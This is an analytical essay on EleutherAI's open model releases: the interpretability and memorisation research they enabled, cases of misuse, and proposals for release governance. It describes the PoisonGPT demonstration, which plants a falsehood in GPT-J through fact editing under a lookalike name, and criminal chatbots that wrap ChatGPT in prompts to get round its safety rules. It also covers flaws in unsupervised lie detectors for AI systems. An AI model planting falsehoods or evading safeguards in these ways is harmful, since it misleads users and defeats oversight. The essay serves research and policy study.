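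Carlini and colleagues could not test the whole Pile, which would have kept one GPU busy for more than 30 years. For most of their experiments they used a sample that deliberately included many repeated passages, and found that three things increased memorisation:

- **Size.** A model ten times larger could recite another 19% of the sample.
- **Repetition.** Passages that appeared more often in the Pile were much easier to extract, though the models also recited some that appeared only a few times.
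- **Longer prompts.** GPT-J completed 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

To rule out the possibility that better models were simply better at guessing, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2 XL, which was trained on different text. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

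GPT-NeoX-20B was left out because its different tokenizer and training setup would have made the comparison unfair. The different tokenizer made the model better at handling computer code.

This study is the clearest case of research that needed EleutherAI's openness, because the researchers needed the training text as well as the model. They could have run the prompts through an API, but without the text they wouldn't have known which prompts to use. Carlini and colleagues also point out that an API's owner could reduce extraction by limiting prompt length. That would protect people's data but make it harder for outsiders to measure how much the model had memorised.

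The work also gave developers a good reason to remove duplicates from their training text, which EleutherAI had not done for GPT-NeoX-20B. Black and colleagues saw no loss of performance from the duplicates, but accepted that anyone building a model for real use should remove them to reduce leaks.

Researchers have since found that models can recite far more training text than these early tests suggested. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) extracted more than 30 million different 50-token passages from GPT-J. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) used the smallest GPT-Neo model to examine the weights involved in memorisation. Newer open-weight models are often harder to study because their developers don't release the training text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) ran its main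 experiments on EleutherAI's models and noted that the full training data for OPT and Llama was not public.

Lawsuits have moved the question from how much a model memorises on average to whether it has memorised a particular book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, took 200 books from Books3, the disputed part of the Pile, and tested 14 models. They calculated the probability that a model would produce the next 50 tokens exactly:

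p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of one token, given all those before it. Even if every factor is 90%, the product is only about 0.5%, so a high product almost always means the model has memorised the passage. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. The researchers could get it to write out almost all of the Harry Potter book from the book's first few words.

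*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) shows that API access can be enough to extract long passages from some commercial models, but warns that such results are hard to reproduce because the services keep changing.

### Larger models repeated more myths

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the full-size GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while a small version answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

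The largest models were generally the least truthful. GPT-J was 17% less truthful than the smallest GPT-Neo model, and the GPT-3 and GPT-2 families showed the same trend. Lin and colleagues explained that larger models are better at imitating their training text, including its mistakes. The full GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that encouraged accuracy, answering 58% of questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person who could look things up.

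These results call for caution for two reasons. The researchers counted "No comment" as truthful, which favours small models that say little of substance, and larger models did give more informative answers. The researchers had also dropped questions that the full-size GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the test was harder on that model by design. GPT-J was a useful comparison because nobody had chosen the questions to make it fail, and its model family showed the same decline.

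Still, the study depended less on EleutherAI than the memorisation work did, and it would have been strong without GPT-J. Lin and colleagues used OpenAI's API both to get their GPT-3 results and to fine-tune a version of GPT-3 to judge other models' answers.

TruthfulQA predicted that fine-tuning would improve truthfulness more than increasing model size would, and this soon proved correct. In HELM, OpenAI's instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 did far better on the TruthfulQA test than any other model. The finding that larger models are less truthful therefore applies to models trained only to predict text, which few people use directly today. The questions and answers have been online since 2021, so a high score may now partly reflect memorisation.

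### Can researchers find out what a model believes?

A model may output something false even when its internal vectors contain the right answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read the answer from those vectors without telling their program which answers were correct. Such a method would be valuable if AI systems one day answered questions that people couldn't check.

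Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns a question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It removes the average difference between "Yes" and "No" statements, then looks for a direction in the vectors that gives each statement a probability of being true. It chooses the direction with the lowest loss:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

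The first part is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small only when one of them is very low, which prevents the program from assigning 50% to every statement.

The method averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions, four percentage points better than the models' own answers. When Burns and colleagues put wrong answers in the prompt to mislead the model UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy did not fall.

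"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" (2022) tested a method for classifying statements as true or false from a model's internal activations, without using labelled answers. Of the six models tested, GPT-J gave the weakest result. The method scored 61.7% on it, compared with 50% for guessing, 56.0% for the model's own answers and 78.1% for a classifier trained on the correct answers. GPT-J was the only GPT-style model in the study, so its result showed that the method worked less well on the kind of model most developers were building. The paper's main finding came from other public models and did not depend on GPT-J.

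Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, found a more basic flaw. Suppose a program ignores the truth and answers "yes" to every question that ends with the word "Banana". For those questions p(yes) is 1 and p(no) is 0, so the loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + 0² = 0, the minimum. Any other feature that divides the questions into two groups can also achieve zero loss.

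The Google researchers then showed that this happens in practice. They added "Banana" to half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. The programs' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many had learned to detect the added word instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the method detected Alice's opinion. This is a serious problem for a lie detector, since an AI system may represent what its users believe as clearly as what is true.

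Farquhar and colleagues ran their main experiments on Chinchilla, which DeepMind had never released. They got similar results on T5, a public Google model that Burns and colleagues had also used, so others could check the criticism. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features before the search begins, but the method does not distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it is imitating.

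### Reading the middle layers

Other researchers tried to read a model's predictions from its intermediate layers. In 2020, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens. A model normally converts only its final layer's vectors into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, so researchers can see how the prediction develops.

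It worked fairly well on GPT-2 but poorly on some other models, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM, because their earlier layers represent information differently from the last. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a small translation for each layer:

logit lens: probabilities = convert(h)

tuned lens: probabilities = convert(Ah + b)

Here h is a vector from a middle layer, and A and b are numbers fitted to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. EleutherAI traces the idea to early 2022, when nostalgebraist, Igor Ostrovsky and Stella Biderman worked on it. Nora Belrose later took over the project and published it with colleagues in 2023 as *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They tested it on models with up to 20 billion parameters and found that changes in predictions from layer to layer could help detect prompts designed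 to manipulate a model.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, by Eric Todd and colleagues (2023), explains part of how few-shot learning works. Given a few pairs of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", GPT-J can supply the opposite of a new word. Todd and colleagues found that a small number of attention heads carry most of the information about which task to do. They averaged each head's output over many prompts and summed the averages into a single vector. When they inserted this vector into GPT-J as it processed a new word without examples, the model often gave the word's opposite. The method also worked on GPT-NeoX-20B and on Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

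### Arithmetic that depends on the training text

GPT-J was better at arithmetic than OpenAI's models of similar size, but it may not have learned a general method. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues compared how often numbers appeared in the Pile with how accurately the model calculated with them. In some tests, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth.

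A person who understands multiplication can multiply an unusual number about as easily as a common one of the same length. The result shows that an average score can be misleading, but it doesn't prove that GPT-J had only memorized answers, since more frequent examples in training could also improve a real skill. Black and colleagues expected the same pattern in GPT-3 and Meta's FairSeq models but could not check because neither OpenAI nor Meta had released its training text.

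This finding applies to the models of 2022 and is weak evidence about current ones. AI systems now prove major open conjectures in mathematics, which they could not do by repeating common sums. The practical lesson that a test score means more if people can check the training text has held up better.

### The unused checkpoints and Pythia

EleutherAI also offered partly trained copies of GPT-NeoX-20B, which researchers could have used to study how the model changed during training, but nobody seriously requested them.

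The likely reasons are practical. Each copy takes up 40 gigabytes, so all 150 would fill about 6 terabytes, and running them requires expensive hardware. A single model also can't show whether a pattern depends on size. GPT-J and the GPT-Neo models differed in code and design, so including them would not have isolated the effect of size.

EleutherAI designed the Pythia models to solve these problems and released them on 16 December 2022, in sizes from 19 million to 13 billion parameters by its count at the time. It trained every size on the same text in the same order and published 154 checkpoints for each. Researchers could therefore find out when a model learned something, which passages it had just been trained on, and whether a larger model learned it sooner. The smallest versions run on an ordinary computer. EleutherAI also trained versions on a copy of the Pile without duplicates, which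 let researchers test the effect of repeated text.

Within a week, two papers had cited Pythia and a dozen people had written to EleutherAI about it. It became a standard tool for studying how training shapes a model, and several of the later memorisation studies used it. All its models were smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B. For this kind of research, a well-planned set of small models was much more useful than one large model, which weakens EleutherAI's original argument that researchers needed scale.

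### How much of this needed the releases?

The table compares the alternatives. "Smaller public model" means one that some other organisation had released, such as GPT-2.

| Research | Would an API have been enough? | Would a smaller public model have been enough? | Did it need public training text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing facts, and the objection to it | No | Mostly: GPT-2 XL gave similar results | No |
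| Memorisation | Only with the training text | No: OpenAI had not released GPT-2's text | Yes |
| Truthfulness and size | Yes | Partly: GPT-2 showed the trend too | No |
| Finding truth without labels | No | Yes | No |
| Logit lens and tuned lens | No | Yes for the idea, but not for testing it at larger sizes | No |
| Function vectors | No | Possibly | No |
| Arithmetic and number frequency | Only with the training text | No, for the same reason as memorisation | Yes |

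A company could have done any of this research on its own models. Google, for example, had the staff, models and data to measure memorisation privately. But outsiders would have had to trust its results. Hase and colleagues' objection shows why it helps when a second group can repeat the experiment.

The table supports the view that interpretability researchers need model weights, but it doesn't show that they needed GPT-NeoX-20B in particular. EleutherAI's most distinctive contribution was models whose training text anyone could search. Meta's OPT models were larger, but they could not replace GPT-J in research that required searching that text.

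The table also doesn't show that the weights had to be open to everyone. Most of these researchers worked at universities or large companies and might well have gained access through an application process like Meta's. The best counterexample is the logit lens, which came from a pseudonymous blogger who probably would not have gained access. An application process would also have slowed down students and made it harder for readers to repeat an experiment.

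The release clearly helped research that safety researchers cared about. An AI alignment grant from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy helped pay for ROME and MEMIT, so at least some funders of safety work thought it relevant. But most of the studies explained something about models without making any of them safer. There is much less evidence that the release reduced harm, and most of it consists of better reasons to remove duplicates from training data and to distrust simple lie detectors.

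Interpretability research has since become more practical. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had found it hard to give a complete account of how a model works, and would now concentrate on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team was having more success with tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable text, which is also the aim of the logit lens. Anthropic already uses such tools to help monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

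In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), EleutherAI researchers and partners including the UK AI Security Institute tested a safeguard meant to survive fine-tuning. They filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt or they were able to search for it.

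## Were the open models misused?

The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* was a precaution against biological weapons, but in 2020 and 2021 people who worried about language models mostly feared that they would produce convincing text cheaply. OpenAI had cited automated abuse as a reason to withhold GPT-2, and its paper on GPT-3 listed misinformation, spam and phishing among the possible misuses. In 2020 Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, who studied extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, found that GPT-3 could produce convincing extremist text. They thought OpenAI's controls were strong, but warned that an unregulated copy could lead to large-scale radicalisation and recruitment.

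EleutherAI was building an open copy of GPT-3. It accepted that people might abuse its models but expected the models to cause little additional harm. The three best-known cases of misuse since then all involve GPT-J, probably because it was cheap to run and anyone could download it.

### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published a video about what he called "the most horrible model on the internet". He had fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the website 4chan, where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. The training data came from a public dataset of more than 134 million posts, according to Annette Vee's *Automated Trolling* (2022). Kilcher called the model GPT-4chan and used it to run bots that posted on the same board as if they were people.

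Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, described what happened in a 2022 article for The Gradient, an online AI magazine. The bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours. They confused many users at first, but the number of their posts all over the board soon gave them away. Even then, nobody on the board suggested that a language model was writing the posts.

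Kilcher also published the model on Hugging Face, the code for running it on a server, and a website where anyone could try it. The model card warned that it was very likely to produce hate speech and strongly advised against using it in the real world without strict limits. Kilcher had already used it to run bots that posted on 4chan, but he did not release the code for the bots.

Hugging Face at first left the model online. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that the card and video gave clear warnings and that researchers could learn from comparing the model with GPT-3, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The company disabled only the feature that let visitors try the model on its page. A few days later it hurriedly built a way to restrict downloads, and soon afterwards it blocked all access. Fortune (2022) reported that Delangue called the 4chan experiment "pretty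 bad and inappropriate" and said Hugging Face would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of it.

By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and some had posted copies elsewhere. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the company, later said that its tool for restricting access had not been ready and that it should probably have asked Kilcher to wait.

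### Kilcher's defence and the open letter

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, said no research ethics board would have approved the experiment. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, argued that the bots had reinforced the board's opinions and might have pushed somebody over the edge. Kilcher replied that nobody had shown him a concrete instance of harm, or even a likely harm that GPT-2 or the original GPT-J could not have caused. He told The Verge that the project was a "prank" and that users of /pol/ expected both bots and very bad language. He thought publishing the model did little to help others do the same, because he had withheld the bots' code and most websites require users to log in.

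Kilcher was right that nobody had documented a specific injury, and 30,000 more hateful posts may not have changed a board like /pol/ much. But his demand for an example was unreasonable, since the readers were anonymous and nobody was studying how the posts affected them. He had also experimented on them without their consent, which would be wrong even if none of them were harmed. Kurenkov pointed out that a programmer who knew little about AI could save a lot of work by starting from the published model. Kilcher could have sent it only to researchers who emailed him, as he did with the records of the bots' conversations.

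Kilcher's claim that GPT-4chan was more "truthful" than GPT-3 has weak support. GPT-4chan scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. But on the multiple-choice version, all the models he compared did worse than random guessing, so fine-tuning could have raised the score just by making the answers more random. On the written version, irrelevant answers count as truthful.

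On 21 June the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning the experiment. Liang and Reich (2022) called it "a clear example of irresponsible practice" and wrote that Kilcher's actions deserved censure. By 5 July, 360 people had signed the statement, including Kurenkov, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and staff at OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and Meta.

In the statement, Liang and Reich objected to Kilcher deceptively posting the model's output on a board that they linked to white-supremacist violence. They accepted that somebody might have a good reason to train a model on toxic text, for example to detect it. They did not condemn open models in general or mention EleutherAI's release of GPT-J. This narrow focus probably made it easier for people with very different views on release to sign.

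### WormGPT

In 2023 a seller on Hack Forums, a website where people trade hacking tools, advertised a chatbot called WormGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff". Sancho and Ciancaglini's *Hype vs. Reality*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, says it went on sale in June for €100 a month or €550 a year. SlashNext, another security company, had WormGPT write an email meant to trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". But SlashNext had a commercial interest in the threat, and two commenters on a Krebs on Security article about WormGPT (2023) found the email unconvincing.

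WormGPT's creator, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told Krebs on Security that the service had used GPT-J since its launch and had about 200 paying customers. Both claims may be unreliable because he was selling the service. According to Security Affairs, SlashNext also said that WormGPT was based on GPT-J, but SlashNext may have relied on the creator for this.

Buyers were less impressed. One review quoted in ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?* called WormGPT "just an old cheap version of ChatGPT" and complained that it was equally restrictive. The reviewer may have run into limits the creator added later. By August 2023 the creator said he had blocked requests about ransomware and financial crime, though he still advertised the chatbot's ability to write malware that antivirus programs would miss. He ended sales on 8 August, the date of the Krebs article,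 and blamed bad publicity.

There is good evidence that somebody sold WormGPT, but only fair evidence that it ran on GPT-J. None of these accounts identifies a victim or a crime committed with it.

Sancho and Ciancaglini thought WormGPT was probably the only real custom language model advertised on Hack Forums. They suspected that rivals such as FraudGPT and DarkBARD, if they worked at all, just passed requests to ChatGPT or Google's Bard with prompts designed to get round the safety rules. They found no meaningful discussion of open models such as Llama among criminals, because ChatGPT already did most of what they wanted. In 2023, criminals seem to have found a good closed model with imperfect safeguards more useful than a poor open model with none.

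### PoisonGPT

PoisonGPT was a demonstration by Mithril Security, a company that wanted people to pay more attention to where their models come from. Huynh and Hardouin showed in *PoisonGPT* that fact editing, which researchers use to study models, could also plant a falsehood in GPT-J without affecting its performance on standard tests. The altered model credited the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin with the first Moon landing.

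Mithril uploaded a model with a planted falsehood to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real developer's name, EleutherAI. Mithril warned on the page that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research, but did not reveal the falsehood, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

This is strong evidence that somebody could pass off an altered model as the original, but it doesn't show that anyone has done so to cause harm. The risk differs from that of Kilcher's bots or WormGPT because the victim is a person who downloads a model in good faith. People who use a company's API can't download a fake by mistake, but they have to trust the company not to alter the model. A cautious user of an open model can at least compare the file with the developer's copy.

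### What the small number of cases shows

| Predicted harm | Best-known case | Evidence that it happened | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist text and harassment | GPT-4chan | Strong: Kilcher published a video of it | Weak: nobody measured the effect on readers |
| Spam, phishing and fraud | WormGPT | Good for the sales, fair for the use of GPT-J | None beyond a test email |
| Disinformation | PoisonGPT | Strong, but only as a demonstration | None |

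None of these cases comes close to the mass disinformation or recruitment that critics feared. The gravest harm that the press has linked to GPT-J was one they had not predicted. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai, and press reports said that the chatbot used GPT-J. It is impossible to know from such reports how much the conversations contributed to his death. Nobody seems to have intended harm, though a commercial product may have failed a vulnerable user. The case is a good reason not to call everything that followed from the release minor.

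The shortage of other cases is only weak evidence that little else happened. Kilcher made a video, WormGPT's seller advertised, and Mithril wrote a blog post, so the public learned of all three from the people responsible. A spammer who ran GPT-J at home would have had every reason to keep quiet, and EleutherAI had no way of knowing. Suppose that each case of misuse has a probability q of coming to light, with the model identified. The chance that none of N cases does so is:

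(1 − q)^N

If each case of misuse had a 1% chance of being noticed, there would be a 37% chance that a hundred cases would all go unnoticed. Nobody knows the real chance, but it is probably low for short texts, because readers can rarely tell what wrote them. A disaster would be much harder to miss, so the record is better evidence against catastrophic harm than against large amounts of ordinary spam.

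### Misuse of closed services

More is known about the misuse of ChatGPT, because OpenAI can examine what its customers type. Some of that misuse was more harmful than any known misuse of GPT-J. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT and OpenAI's API and was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. OpenAI inferred this from the scammers' own messages, which it could not verify, and banned their accounts.

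In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had also banned accounts behind two propaganda campaigns (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and forged leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. The articles date from July 2025 to October 2026, so the operators may have used ChatGPT for more than a year before OpenAI stopped them.

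These reports don't establish that closed models are misused more than open ones, because ChatGPT has far more users than GPT-J ever had, and OpenAI looks for abuse and publishes some of what it finds. The reports do show that a developer can cut off people who misuse its API, though often only after they have done some damage. OpenAI is also reporting on its own vigilance, and it can't report misuse it failed to detect.

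Cutting somebody off from one model does not always stop them. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The user's reports also described a much larger programme of harassment and propaganda that had hundreds of staff and ran the Chinese open models DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers.

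OpenAI learned about this use of open models only because the user pasted the reports into ChatGPT. The group had a state behind it and still used open models, which is further evidence against EleutherAI's assumption that the most dangerous actors would build their own.

The campaign against Takaichi had little visible effect, though. The most popular meme that OpenAI found on one site had 108 views, and the campaign's posts on X typically got no response. In a separate Russian operation, some AI-written posts had tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch had almost none, mainly because some accounts were more popular. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate fake think tank that seems to have reached few people. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality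 of propaganda but says it is still uncertain whether these campaigns change public opinion.

The predictions of 2020 and 2021 concentrated on the cost of writing. They have not come true in any obvious way, partly because propagandists also need an audience, which a language model does not supply. This supports EleutherAI's point about troll farms and social media algorithms.

### Why the record doesn't settle the question for stronger models

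These cases show only that releasing models with 6 billion to 176 billion parameters in 2021 and 2022 led to no known catastrophe or documented wave of propaganda. The evidence is strongest for GPT-J, which many people used. It is weaker for OPT-175B, which Meta gave only to approved applicants, and for BLOOM and YaLM-100B, which few people had the hardware to run.

These models were also poor tools for most crimes. They could write plausible paragraphs, but they were unreliable at following instructions and writing programs, and from late 2022 criminals could use ChatGPT instead. The models' weakness protected against misuse, but that protection disappears as open models improve, and the Chinese operation already found some of these models good enough to use.

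A much more capable model could also cause different kinds of harm. A propagandist using GPT-J still had to find readers, but someone using a model to break into a computer network doesn't need any. GPT-J's record is almost no evidence about that risk, because GPT-J wasn't capable of such an attack. To judge a stronger model, a developer would have to test before release what it can do, including once it has been fine-tuned to remove its safeguards.

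## Who proposed rules for releasing models, and what became of them?

In 2022 no law in the United States or Europe specifically required developers to test a language model before releasing it, or to show anyone the results. Each developer set its own release policy. Between 2021 and 2023 several groups proposed ways to give outsiders a say in release decisions, or at least to help developers make them more carefully.

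### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The earliest of these proposals was *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, published in May 2021 by Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. It followed two years of meetings with researchers and makes six recommendations, two each for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals.

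The Partnership on AI recommended that researchers state what is new in their work, what harm it could do and how much computing it took, which gives a rough idea of what a malicious group would need to build something similar. It said leaders should discuss possible harms early in a project and praise staff who point them out. It also said conferences should check whether authors have thought seriously about harm, and should send worrying papers to a separate panel of experts from several fields, who could ask for cuts, a staged release or restricted access to the code. It warned against judging a paper only by the risks its authors had listed, because authors would then have a reason to leave out the worst ones.

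When Meta released OPT-175B, Zhang and colleagues cited this document and wrote that they were following its recommendations for individual researchers by publishing their logbook and code and giving researchers the weights. This is a generous reading, because the recommendations cover what a paper should disclose and barely address who should get a model. Those that might have led someone outside Meta to review the release were addressed to conferences, and Meta announced OPT online without waiting for a conference.

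The Partnership also wanted the field to consider an advisory body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on biological research that people could misuse. It acknowledged that the board covers only one country and that its authority is uncertain. The board once recommended removing parts of some research but changed its mind when the scientists revised their manuscript, so nobody found out whether the scientists would have complied. The Partnership also warned that the reviews it recommended might be too slow for AI research, become a formality, or make people feel safer than they were.

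### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, a researcher at Oxford, argues in *Structured Access* (2022) that debates about what to publish overlook that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use without having a copy. A developer that publishes the information can't choose how people use it. Microsoft researchers tried to control the use of a chatbot called DialoGPT because its replies were often offensive. They released it without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online.

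Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it remotely. This requires controls on who may use the model, for what and how much, and further controls to stop users from getting round those limits by altering or copying the model. The developer can later change the rules or withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's API for GPT-3, but he wanted such services to let researchers do much more. Under his proposal, a researcher could write a program to analyse the model's internal workings and send it to the developer, which would run it and return the results. This would partly answer EleutherAI's best argument for releasing weights. It would suit experiments already designed, such as tracing where a fact passes through a model, better than exploratory work, because a researcher who tries twenty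 ideas in an afternoon would have to submit twenty programs. Shevlane also left open how much a developer could reveal before it helped outsiders to rebuild the model.

EleutherAI had already dismissed this kind of arrangement in 2021. It thought putting a model behind a commercial API had "many of the hallmarks of security theatre", because doing so required almost nothing of a large company and let the company claim to have contributed to safety.

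Shevlane accepted that structured access could put too much power in developers' hands, and suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He also doubted that giving everyone a model spreads power as widely as people assume, since each user can do what they like with it but gains no say over what others do. He argued that if handcuffs became widely available, the police would benefit most, because they have the legal authority to arrest people. The comparison fits workplace surveillance software, which employees can't use on their employers, but it fits research less well, because GPT-J's weights were most valuable to people who couldn't have trained such a model themselves.

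Shevlane proposed a shared platform, a "GitHub for structured access", for small developers that could not easily afford to run a service like OpenAI's. It would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who could use which capabilities.

### How the Stanford review board would have worked

On 17 May 2022, two weeks after Meta announced OPT-175B, four Stanford researchers proposed a board to advise on releases of foundation models, Stanford's term for large models that people can adapt to many tasks. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) gave two reasons why developers should not each decide alone. One developer could do serious harm by releasing a dangerous model, and developers that didn't share what they had learned would repeat each other's mistakes. The researchers had consulted people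 on most sides of the dispute, including Susan Zhang of Meta, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Miles Brundage of OpenAI.

The board would deal only with access for outside researchers, and would leave commercial products alone. Suppose Meta had used it for OPT-175B, and a researcher at a small charity wanted to know which parts of the model produce toxic text:

1. Meta publishes a call for proposals. It describes the OPT models and names the research it considers most urgent, perhaps on toxicity and bias.
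2. The researcher submits two or three pages. They set out the aim, any early results from the smaller OPT models, the type of access and amount of computing needed, and a plan for limiting harm, such as keeping the most effective toxic prompts private.
3. At least three board members review the proposal, one of them from Meta. They consider its scientific merit, its importance and how well it deals with the risks. They can put questions to the researcher and negotiate, for example by suggesting that she work with the weights on Meta's computers instead of downloading them.
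4. The chairs summarise the reviews and recommend that Meta approve, reject or defer the proposal. Meta makes the final decision.
5. If Meta approves, it gives the researcher the agreed access.

The board's advice would therefore not be binding. Its only real force would be publicity, since Liang and colleagues wanted people to see when a developer had gone against a recommendation. They also thought the discussion would sometimes change the developer's mind.

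This would have improved on Meta's own procedure in some ways. Meta's priority rules might have counted against the charity researcher, whereas the board would have judged her plan. The Tsinghua group, whose applications Meta left unapproved for months, could at least have cited a recommendation, though Meta could still have been slow to act on it.

The board would also have needed many reviewers. Meta received more than 4,500 requests for OPT-175B in twelve weeks. If each request had needed three one-hour reviews, the work would have taken 13,500 hours, or about 28 people working full-time over the same period. Requiring a proposal would have deterred casual applicants, so the workload might have been much lower, but Liang and colleagues were probably right to suggest starting small.

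GPT-NeoX-20B fits the scheme badly because EleutherAI wanted everyone to have the weights, so there would have been no applications to review. Only the proposal's advice on staging applies. A developer would release a model first to trusted colleagues, then to approved applicants, and to the public only after people had had time to study it and it had met a safety standard. The developer would also consider what other models were already available. EleutherAI skipped these stages, and its one-week delay was only meant to thank its donors. The model might well have met the safety standard, since Meta had just released a 13-billion-parameter model of similar ability, but nobody can say for certain because the proposal doesn't define the standard.

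### Objections to the board

Liang and colleagues did not say who would appoint the board. They wanted members from universities, companies and civil society. They recognised that the public would not trust a board dominated by developers, but thought that one without any developers might achieve little and lose touch with reality. A mixed board is sensible, but whoever chose its members would have considerable influence over what counted as responsible research.

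Critics had raised a related worry the year before, when Stanford held a workshop on foundation models. Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, warned that widening access to the resources for building such models could give more power to the few companies that controlled them (Tech Brew, 2021). Biderman compared industry control of research to the time when doctors endorsed cigarettes. A review board might have reduced this danger by exposing unreasonable refusals, but it would also have left companies in charge of the models and made their control look more respectable.

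The most serious weakness is that a developer could ignore the board. Liang and colleagues started from the danger that a single developer would release something harmful, but their board could advise only developers that chose to take part. They replied that norms would grow out of many individual decisions, and that developers would join to get advice and help from outside researchers. That could have worked with a company like Meta, which was already vetting applicants, but it gave EleutherAI no reason to change course.

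Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, helps explain why voluntary rules were so weak. AI research consists of many groups with few obligations to one another, and researchers build their careers by publishing. A leading laboratory can control access to a new model for a while, but once it announces its work, others can start to copy it. Developers did sometimes defer to each other. When the Israeli company AI21 Labs had a model like GPT-2, it followed OpenAI's release timetable, although it didn't think the risks called for one. But Shevlane concluded that none of the arrangements he had studied (GPT-2's staged release, GPT-3's API and ethics reviews at conferences) could cope with a model that threatened humanity's survival.

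### Four answers to the question of who decides

On 2 June 2022, two weeks after the Stanford proposal, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, published a joint statement of principles, *Best practices for deploying language models*. It advises developers to ban harmful uses such as spam and fraud, test their models thoroughly, document known weaknesses, share what they learn about misuse and respect the workers who review a model's output.

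The companies hoped that these principles would be useful however a developer released its model. Testing and documentation are useful either way, but most of the suggested enforcement methods, such as limiting how much each customer can use the model and watching for unusual activity, need an API. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied statements of support, but Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI did not. Three companies had written the rules for their own industry, and Percy Liang, while welcoming the principles, added that "the legitimacy of the process" mattered as well as the result.

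OpenAI's case for deciding by itself rested largely on experience. The company explained in *Language model safety and misuse* that running an API had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have, and that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. This is a good argument for monitoring, but a weaker one for letting the company that profits from the service be the only one to judge it.

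The other groups had given different answers through what they did:

| Group and model | Who decided on the release | Who could reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, GPT-NeoX-20B | The volunteers who built it | Nobody |
| BigScience, BLOOM | The workshop's participants, guided by a shared charter | Nobody, though the licence forbade some uses |
| Meta, OPT-175B | The company, one applicant at a time | Meta could refuse new applicants but not recover copies |
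| OpenAI, GPT-3 | The company, one application at a time | OpenAI, at any time |

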